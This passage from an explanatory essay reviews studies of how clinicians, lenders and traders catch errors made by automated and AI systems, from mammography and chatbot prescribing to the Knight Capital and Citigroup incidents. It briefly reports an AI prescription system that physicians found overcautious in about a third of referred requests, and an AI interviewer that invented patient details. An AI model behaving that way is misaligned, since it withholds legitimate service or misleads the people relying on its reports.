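### Wrong answers from a language model

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with fluent reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of how such advice affects physicians, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half received the model's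 unaltered recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians who received the altered recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9%. Three physicians marked the reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received.

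These averages include the three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap of 14.4 points came from the three cases with wrong advice, where it must have been twice as large. First-choice accuracy on those three would then be about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the errors probably lowered accuracy among those who read them by more than the group average shows.

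The trial compares wrong advice with good advice, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their unaided baseline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that everyone in Qazi's trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not remove the problem but can't show whether training reduced it.

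### Reviewing only what the AI flags

An earlier experiment with breast X-rays found some of the lowest accuracy on wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious an image looks. The suggested category was right for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced, 24.8% for moderately experienced and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

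Inexperienced radiologists may have followed fewer than 80% of the wrong suggestions, because the scale has several categories and someone could reject the AI's category but still choose another wrong one. The radiologists also never rated the images without help, as Diagnostic Imaging noted at the time, so the 12 images may have been harder. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working system. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

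*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) dealt with two of these problems by using a commercial AI system and having the same people read with and without it. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examined 60 cases without the AI, then again six weeks later with the AI marking suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms.

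Readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they used it. These experienced readers were therefore vulnerable to omission errors. They did better on the AI's false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of those cases with the AI compared with 21% without it. A false alarm marks a particular spot that readers can inspect and dismiss, but they have no such spot to check when the AI misses a cancer.

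Pesapane, a breast radiologist, attributes the missed cancers to a narrower visual search, but the eye-tracking data support this only weakly. On those cases, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down about 6% from 0.47, while detection fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and discounted it because the AI had not marked it, much as the students in the space capsule experiment opened the right readings without taking them in. Readers may also have become more reluctant in general to call a woman back for tests, which would explain both results. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the AI's correct output did not change how readers searched, which is some evidence against a general change.

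AI marks that draw radiologists' attention are useful when they are correct. Hall (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI system. With it, they looked longer at areas containing lesions and were slightly better overall at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue.

Logs can show this habit through reading times and the locations of findings. In Taib's experiment, readers spent 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Unmarked images may just be simpler, so a more useful sign is a decline over months in the time a reader spends on them. If a radiologist used to report abnormalities outside the marked areas and now almost never does, either the AI has become very good or the radiologist has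 stopped looking there. Adding cases with known cancers but no marks would show which explanation is right.

### Why the catch rates differ

The experiments give very different answers to how often clinicians get a case right when the AI gets it wrong.

| Study | Share of AI output that was wrong | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 33% | 83% of doses stopped |
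| Qazi and colleagues | 50% | About 62% of diagnoses correct (estimate) |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 100% | 58% of suggestions rejected |
| Rainey and colleagues | 43% | 57.5% of diagnoses correct |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | 47% | 39% of cancers detected |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 20–46% of ratings correct |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the spread. A tenfold overdose is easier to recognise than a mammogram placed in the wrong category, and a physician who has just chosen a dose can compare the advice with that dose. The 58% and 57.5% figures come from yes-or-no questions, where guessing alone would score about 50%.

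The AI was wrong at least 30% of the time in every experiment, far more often than a hospital should tolerate. People are more likely to miss what they rarely see, so clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors when the AI is almost always right. But clinicians at work can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which may help them catch more.

Evidence from ordinary care is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians therefore caught about 75% of these errors, which a trained person can check for by looking at the trace.

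### Medication alerts and alert fatigue

Unlike most advice to clinicians, medication alerts appear after the clinician has ordered a drug. The software, which usually follows fixed rules, warns of an allergy, an interaction with another medicine or poor kidney function. Clinicians can override most of these warnings with a click.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about two million orders, which triggered 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. These figures suggest that clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

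The type of alert made an enormous difference:

| Alert | Overridden | Appropriate overrides | Alerts wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | About 6% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | About 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but most of the overridden allergy alerts were useless, while most of the overridden kidney alerts were right. Override rates can therefore mislead in the same way as approval rates. Sánchez adds that a high override rate may reflect either vigilance or fatigue.

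People develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings without reading them, when most warnings are useless. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had tested it independently. A later test of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of its alerts were false. The model also gave no warning in two-thirds of sepsis cases, so clinicians could not safely assume that a patient without an alert did not have sepsis.

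Alert fatigue should appear in logs as very fast dismissals, with dangerous interactions dismissed as quickly as trivial ones. Clinicians may also give the same reason for every override, or override more as the number of alerts in a shift rises. Speed alone does not prove fatigue, because an experienced doctor can recognise a familiar false alarm in a second. A pharmacist who reviews a random sample of overrides for each type of alert can tell fatigue from sound quick judgment, and can also find the rules that produce mostly useless warnings.

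## AI decisions reviewed by clinicians

If a clinician ignores a medication alert, the order they wrote still goes through. Other medical AI systems' outputs take effect unless a person steps in. These systems determine how many radiologists read a scan, report an X-ray as normal, change an insulin dose or send a prescription to a pharmacy.

### One radiologist or two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Scans scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one. Nobody reviewed how many radiologists each scan was assigned, so if the software gave a low score to a scan with cancer, only one radiologist could catch the mistake.

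*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to two radiologists without AI. The trial measured missed cancers using interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. Some of these grow after the scan, so not all of them were missed. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

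| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row is calculated from the first two: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The upper end is just below the 20% increase the researchers set as their limit. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI.

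The trial removed a reader from most scans and added the AI's marks at the same time, so it can't show whether dropping the second reader led to missed cancers that the marks then offset. Norwegian data suggest where such misses might occur. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which they had not found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had a single reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second at 44.5%, so the update improved detection only of the kind of cancers that radiologists already find.

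### Warnings that radiologists dismiss

The software in Germany's PRAIM study had less power, because two radiologists still read every scan. It tagged the scans it rated least suspicious as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the scans it rated most suspicious to be clear, the software showed a warning with the area marked, which the radiologist had to accept or reject. When either radiologist found a scan suspicious, a panel including both of them and a head radiologist decided whether to call the woman back for tests.

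*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and some used it mainly for scans tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

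In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 AI warnings and rejected 1,156 of them (52%). They accepted the other 1,077, but the panel called back only 541 of those women (50%). Tests found cancer in 204 of the 541 (38%), compared with about 15% of all women called back in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the warnings, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of them independently.

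Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,692 dismissed warnings were right, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up. If 1% were right, radiologists and panels together acted on 92% of all correct warnings, but if 5% were right, they acted on only 71%.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, a single radiologist could not make the first of these dismissals. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that scans above a set risk score went to the panel even if neither radiologist had flagged them, though the panel could still dismiss them.

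### Looking again at scans the AI calls normal

PRAIM's software also rated the scans that radiologists read without it, which makes it possible to compare how radiologists handled scans the software rated as normal, with and without its help.

| Scans the AI rated normal | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the panel | 5.2% | 5.1% |
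| Called back for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

At the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists using the AI would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. They may have read these scans less carefully because of the tag. Their median reading time was 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans with neither a tag nor a warning. But they sent just as many of the tagged scans to the panel, the groups were not randomly assigned, and with only 45 cancers in total the gap could be due to chance. Even if the tag made them miss 16 cancers, the warnings helped find many more.

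If both radiologists spent the average of 39 seconds on each scan, they read for nearly 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers they found. They also called back 94 women without cancer for each woman who had it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group (instead of 17.6% more) and called back 15% fewer women. This calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

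### Reports that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and passes the rest to one. The doctor who ordered the X-ray can question a normal report if it doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. Otherwise, a mistake is discovered through an audit or when the disease gets worse.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested Oxipit's system on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. Ten of the 130 X-rays it cleared were therefore abnormal, or one in 13. The share was high because most of these patients had abnormal X-rays. If only 10% had, about one cleared X-ray in 280 would be abnormal. To judge such a system, a hospital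 therefore needs to know how common disease is among its own patients as well as the system's catch rate.

An audit takes a lot of reading too. By the 3/*n* rule from the section on measurement, radiologists would have to reread 3,000 cleared X-rays and find no abnormalities to show that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrongly cleared.

In diabetic eye screening, specialists catch an AI system's unnecessary referrals more readily than its missed cases. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Its main trial, by Abràmoff and colleagues, found that it detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. At those rates, if 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the system will miss about 26 of them and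 refer about 74 of the others unnecessarily. An eye specialist will soon discover the unnecessary referrals. The missed patients go home without seeing a specialist, so a clinic that relies on specialists to report mistakes won't hear about them. Their disease is found at the next screening or when their sight worsens.

### Insulin pumps and sleeping patients

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest case of a medical system that acts before a person reviews its decision. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to a pump. Control-IQ, a widely used controller made by Tandem, predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. If it predicts a high level, it can also give a correction dose by itself, but no more than once an hour and only 60% of the calculated correction, up to a fixed maximum.

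The patient can stop the insulin or switch off the automation at any time. But the controller makes up to 288 adjustments a day, and the patient is probably asleep for a third of them. The hourly limit and the reduced dose matter more than the patient's vigilance, because they keep a single mistake small enough to correct using later readings.

Later adjustments by an automated insulin pump protect less well against a faulty sensor, because they rely on the same wrong readings. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could read too low. A pump that uses such a reading withholds insulin the patient needs. Patients can catch the error with a finger-prick test if they have a reason to do one.

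In a six-month trial of Control-IQ with 168 people, Brown and colleagues (2019) found that automation increased the share of time with glucose in the target range from 61% to 71%. The share stayed at 59% in the comparison group, which used a sensor and a pump but chose its own doses. The controller did not recommend doses to this group, so the trial compared automation with manual control rather than with advice.

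An older trial comes closer to comparing advice with veto. Bergenstal and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, gave 247 people with diabetes a pump and a sensor that warned of low glucose. In a randomly chosen half, the pump also stopped the insulin for up to two hours unless the patient restarted it. That group had 1.5 nighttime episodes of low glucose per week, compared with 2.2 in the group that had to respond to the warnings themselves. Average glucose over the three months was no worse.

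A sleeping patient, like the unconscious F-16 pilot, depends on what happens when no one intervenes. But the benefit came from acting on correct readings. The trial did not measure how often patients noticed and reversed a stop caused by a false reading, so it does not show how often the veto catches errors.

### Physicians who sign off on an AI's interview

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of AMIE, Google's medical language model system, that is designed to give patients medical advice only after a physician approves it. AMIE questions the patient by text chat, while a separate program checks each of its replies and rewrites any that contain advice. AMIE then writes a note and a message with its proposed diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads and edits the note, then either sends the message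 or arranges a follow-up.

In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, physicians accepted the AI's message 56 times, with or without edits. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit 27 of the 60 messages. Independent physicians then compared the diagnoses before and after the edits and found that the edits had improved the diagnosis in four cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference to its quality in 43.

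The leading diagnosis was right in about 82% of cases, which left limited room for improvement but doesn't explain why more diagnoses got worse than better. Part of the reason may be that physicians often shortened the AI's long notes, for example by deleting the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which the raters may have wanted to see. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the physicians and raters had different uses for the notes in mind. The physicians did consistently correct details the AI had made up. Comparing a note with a transcript is easier than finding a better diagnosis, so review may work well for invented symptoms and poorly for errors of judgement.

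The review took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. The experiment randomised whether an AI or a human clinician did the interview. Because every interview went through the same approval step, the experiment can't show whether approval catches more errors than another arrangement.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk of harm. None of the physicians had to, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%.

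A chat that the supervising physician never stopped can still contain mistakes. The physicians spoke to patients straight afterwards and had instructions to correct anything the AI had got wrong. The AI's list of possible diagnoses left out the final one in 10% of cases, but nobody acted on the list alone because every patient then saw another clinician. This is a very safe way to test a system, but it takes up a physician's time for every conversation. A French service called Mo, which Vedadi and colleagues describe, takes less of that time by having a general practitioner check each reply within 15 minutes, though a patient may already have followed the reply by then.

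### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions. The chatbot checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a national pharmacy database. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or prescribe controlled drugs. The drugs it can renew include apixaban, a blood thinner.

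The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives the AI more freedom in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Who can object before the physician looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Nothing goes out |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Pharmacist or patient |
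| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Pharmacist or patient |

Phase 1 requires a physician's approval. The later phases have no veto step, because the prescription doesn't wait for a physician's objection. Pharmacists can see from a label that an AI issued the renewal, and they can refer it to a physician. The pharmacist is therefore the last professional who can reliably stop a wrong renewal before the patient takes the medicine. Physician reviews in the later phases are monitoring, and they help that patient only if they happen quickly. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says phase 2 reviews will come soon after the prescription, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of only 10% of cases in that phase.

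Utah has published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, but not the number of cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed these cases and usually considered the extra information unnecessary. Overall, at least one physician accepted 97% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who found it overcautious in 31% of them.

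For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and both physicians would question about 22. The AI would also pass on about 87 requests that it could have renewed.

These figures don't show what share of the AI's errors the physicians caught. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a wrong renewal that the first approved counts as agreement and nobody looks at it again. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, says that an independent evaluation has begun and that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But if physicians often disagree among themselves, a disagreement with the AI doesn't show whether the AI or the physician is wrong.

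Reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected, which may leave out, for example, a recent stomach bleed the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, which would give reviewers a separate source to check.

The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also summarises Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These results are encouraging, but 250 patients are too few to establish that serious errors are rare. If each patient makes one request and the AI recommends 180 renewals, finding no errors among them would still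 be consistent with an error rate of 1.7%.

Rare errors would come to light slowly in Phase 3. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and five were wrong, a random 10% sample would have a 59% chance of containing none of the five.

In April 2026, 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of phase 1, but not evidence that the later phases are safe. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing everything and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

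### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to receive the same AI output either as advice or as an action they could veto, and no published trial appears to have done so. MASAI changed the number of readers, the AMIE experiment changed who interviewed the patient, and Utah's phases move all patients at once. Bergenstal's insulin trial comes closest, but its reviewers were patients and it did not count the errors they caught.

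Utah could run such a trial with few changes. It could randomly assign renewals to wait for a physician's approval or to go to the pharmacy after four hours unless a physician objects. Independent reviewers with the full health record would judge a random sample from both groups, including renewals that nobody had questioned. The trial could also seed errors by including fictitious patients whose prescriptions the AI should not renew, as long as the pharmacy never filled the orders.

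## Lending decisions and automatic trading

Lenders have run the kind of randomised experiment that medicine lacks, though on the narrower question of whether people decide better when a model's advice is easy to override. Lenders also find out fairly soon which decisions were right, because they can see whether borrowers pay on time.

### Making the model easier to override

Suppliers often lend to business customers by letting them pay for goods weeks after delivery. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with 428 suppliers that subscribed to a credit-scoring service. The service's neural network scored each customer's likelihood of paying on time from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. Suppliers could already depart from the recommendation, but some had very little freedom to do so and others needed a manager's permission.

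In late November 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider. It started at the recommended limit, and moving it changed the limit printed in the credit report that many suppliers needed for internal approval. Both groups received advice throughout, so the experiment tested how much the ease of overriding it matters.

The suppliers with the slider deviated 18% more from the model's recommendations than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and didn't lend more overall. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among their customers than among the control group's, and fewer debts went to collection agencies.

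The benefit came from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. Suppliers probably had information the model lacked about obscure customers they had dealt with for years, but little to add about companies with plenty of public data.

Payments got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted some late payments to win big customers, since orders grew much more at suppliers with the slider. If so, counting late payments would classify some profitable overrides as mistakes. Costello and colleagues could not check this because they couldn't match the orders to individual customers. The scoring service also didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer overrides from the amounts lent, and the experiment gives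 no catch rate.

Human reviewers may sometimes improve on an algorithm's risk assessment even without private knowledge. The American platform LendingClub set interest rates by algorithm and sent some borrowers, chosen at random, for human verification. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that those who went through verification paid higher rates. The increases also predicted defaults better than the algorithm's rating alone. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, but a further analysis suggested that the reviewers had mostly recognised existing risk. Some of the increases may still have been due only to caution.

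### Overrides that help and overrides that don't

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses let an AI system make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back, partly because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject too many applicants. The officers now read the AI's report, meet the applicant online for about 30 minutes, and decide.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. Officers also lent more than the AI suggested, at lower interest and for longer. Their average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, 1.7% less than the estimated 13,377 yuan on the AI's terms. The officers' terms did better than the AI's on 52% of loans, but a few very bad decisions pulled their average down.

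The 1.7% estimate doesn't show that the officers were wrong to override the AI's refusals. It uses the loan size and interest rate the AI suggested even for applicants it recommended refusing, although following the AI would have meant not lending to them. The estimate therefore mostly compares loan terms. The data also exclude every application that an officer rejected, so they can't show how often officers caught a bad loan the AI had recommended.

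In the study, officers added more value when their notes recorded facts the AI lacked, such as a son's offer to help pay the interest. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or decided late on a Friday with a weekly target to meet. Complicated applications and tiredness also reduced the value they added. After the company began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations in July 2024, most of these conflicts of interest had a smaller effect, but complexity and fatigue had a larger one.

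A reviewer with a sales target has a reason to approve whatever the AI says, and a reviewer's incentives are easier to change than their attention. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. They followed the ordinary human process, so the experiment does not show how well they would have reviewed the algorithm's decisions, but it suggests that sending reviewers only the hardest cases could give them the ones they judge worst.

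In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) found a case in which people and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. Loan evaluators in a field experiment saw either limited or extensive information about each applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators tended to catch errors when the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted each other. Seeing the reasons helped them choose better when to disagree, without making them disagree much more often. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main gain was fewer rejections of people who would have repaid.

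### Reviewing fraud alerts

A lender may have half an hour with an applicant, while fraud analysts working through a queue of card payments have far less time for each.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied analysts at a large online retailer. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of all payments) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the remaining 15% or so, plus some payments that other rules pick out. They can approve a payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer.

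About 15% of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent. This is the hit rate of the alerts, the share that turn out to be right, and it is not the analysts' catch rate. Accuracy, which would again flatter someone who approved everything, also ignores what each payment is worth, so the researchers measured money lost through wrong decisions. If a missed fraud costs *a* times the value of the payment and a wrongly rejected sale costs *b* times, the analyst should reject when the probability of fraud exceeds

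*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If a missed fraud costs 1.5 and a false alarm costs 0.5 (both figures are invented), stopping a case lowers the expected cost once the chance of fraud exceeds 25%. An analyst who waits until fraud is more likely than not will let too much of it through.

The researchers found no evidence that analysts did better when they also saw which facts had most influenced the model's score. An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found a benefit, but half the payments in it were fraudulent, and it counted correct decisions without regard to money. Explanations helped Wang's loan evaluators, perhaps because they could spot a contradiction between the algorithm's reasons. The fraud experiments used only a handful of analysts, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

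Public figures on how much fraud analysts catch are scarce, so *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, uses guesses. It assumes that analysts stop 85% of the payments they review in which a thief has taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which a swindler has persuaded the real customer to pay. The gap makes sense because a thief may use an unfamiliar device, whereas a deceived customer uses their own.

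The retailer's system acts alone on most payments, and a fraudulent payment that scores 400 will usually go through without an analyst seeing it. A larger share of stock trading is automatic, and errors there can grow before anyone has time to read about them.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what went wrong.

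The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-off setting. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Knight's systems began sending automatic warning emails to a group of staff at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, and had sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and the old function, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

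When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which could not detect that its orders were complete and kept sending more. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

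Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits on them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run the old function too.

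Staff could therefore have stopped the router at any point in the 45 minutes, but they had no rule telling them to disconnect it first and diagnose the problem afterwards. They needed to know what was wrong to repair the router, but could have disconnected it once they saw that something was badly wrong.

Knight had a $2 million maximum position for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected that limit to the router. The $6.65 billion position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so an automatic block at $2 million would have tripped almost at once.

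### Citigroup, May 2022

A person made the initial mistake at Citigroup's London trading business. Two British regulators fined the firm in 2024: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest timeline.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share-index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

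The trader checked one field that should have shown the order's value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed the mistyped number with a minus sign, −58,000,000, which looked like the expected sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 came from hard limits. The other 646 were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The warning about the size of the whole order, which should have been the most useful, showed only that the total could not be found because market data were missing. A final window showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

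An algorithm began selling the shares in small portions, intending to spread them over the day.

| What stopped the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 still active | Up to $24.6 billion |

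At 9:07 the trader checked a separate risk system, expecting the desk to hold about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold. The system showed that the desk had instead sold $800 million more than it held, and the gap was widening. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

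Cancelling the order stopped at least $23.2 billion of further sales, which is the $24.6 billion still active minus everything already sold. If those sales had lost money at the same rate, the loss would have grown by about $800 million. This estimate is rough, because larger sales could have pushed prices down further, and other automatic controls might have suspended the sales first.

The automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about 94% of the order by value. Only 0.3% reached the market, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. When errors can be this large, a high catch rate by value doesn't rule out serious damage.

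The same trader approved the order twice and then stopped it. The trader missed the error at approval because the screens showed a large number of warnings and a figure that seemed to confirm the mistake. The trader later caught it by comparing a clear expectation with a separate system, and the algorithm was selling slowly enough to leave time to cancel.

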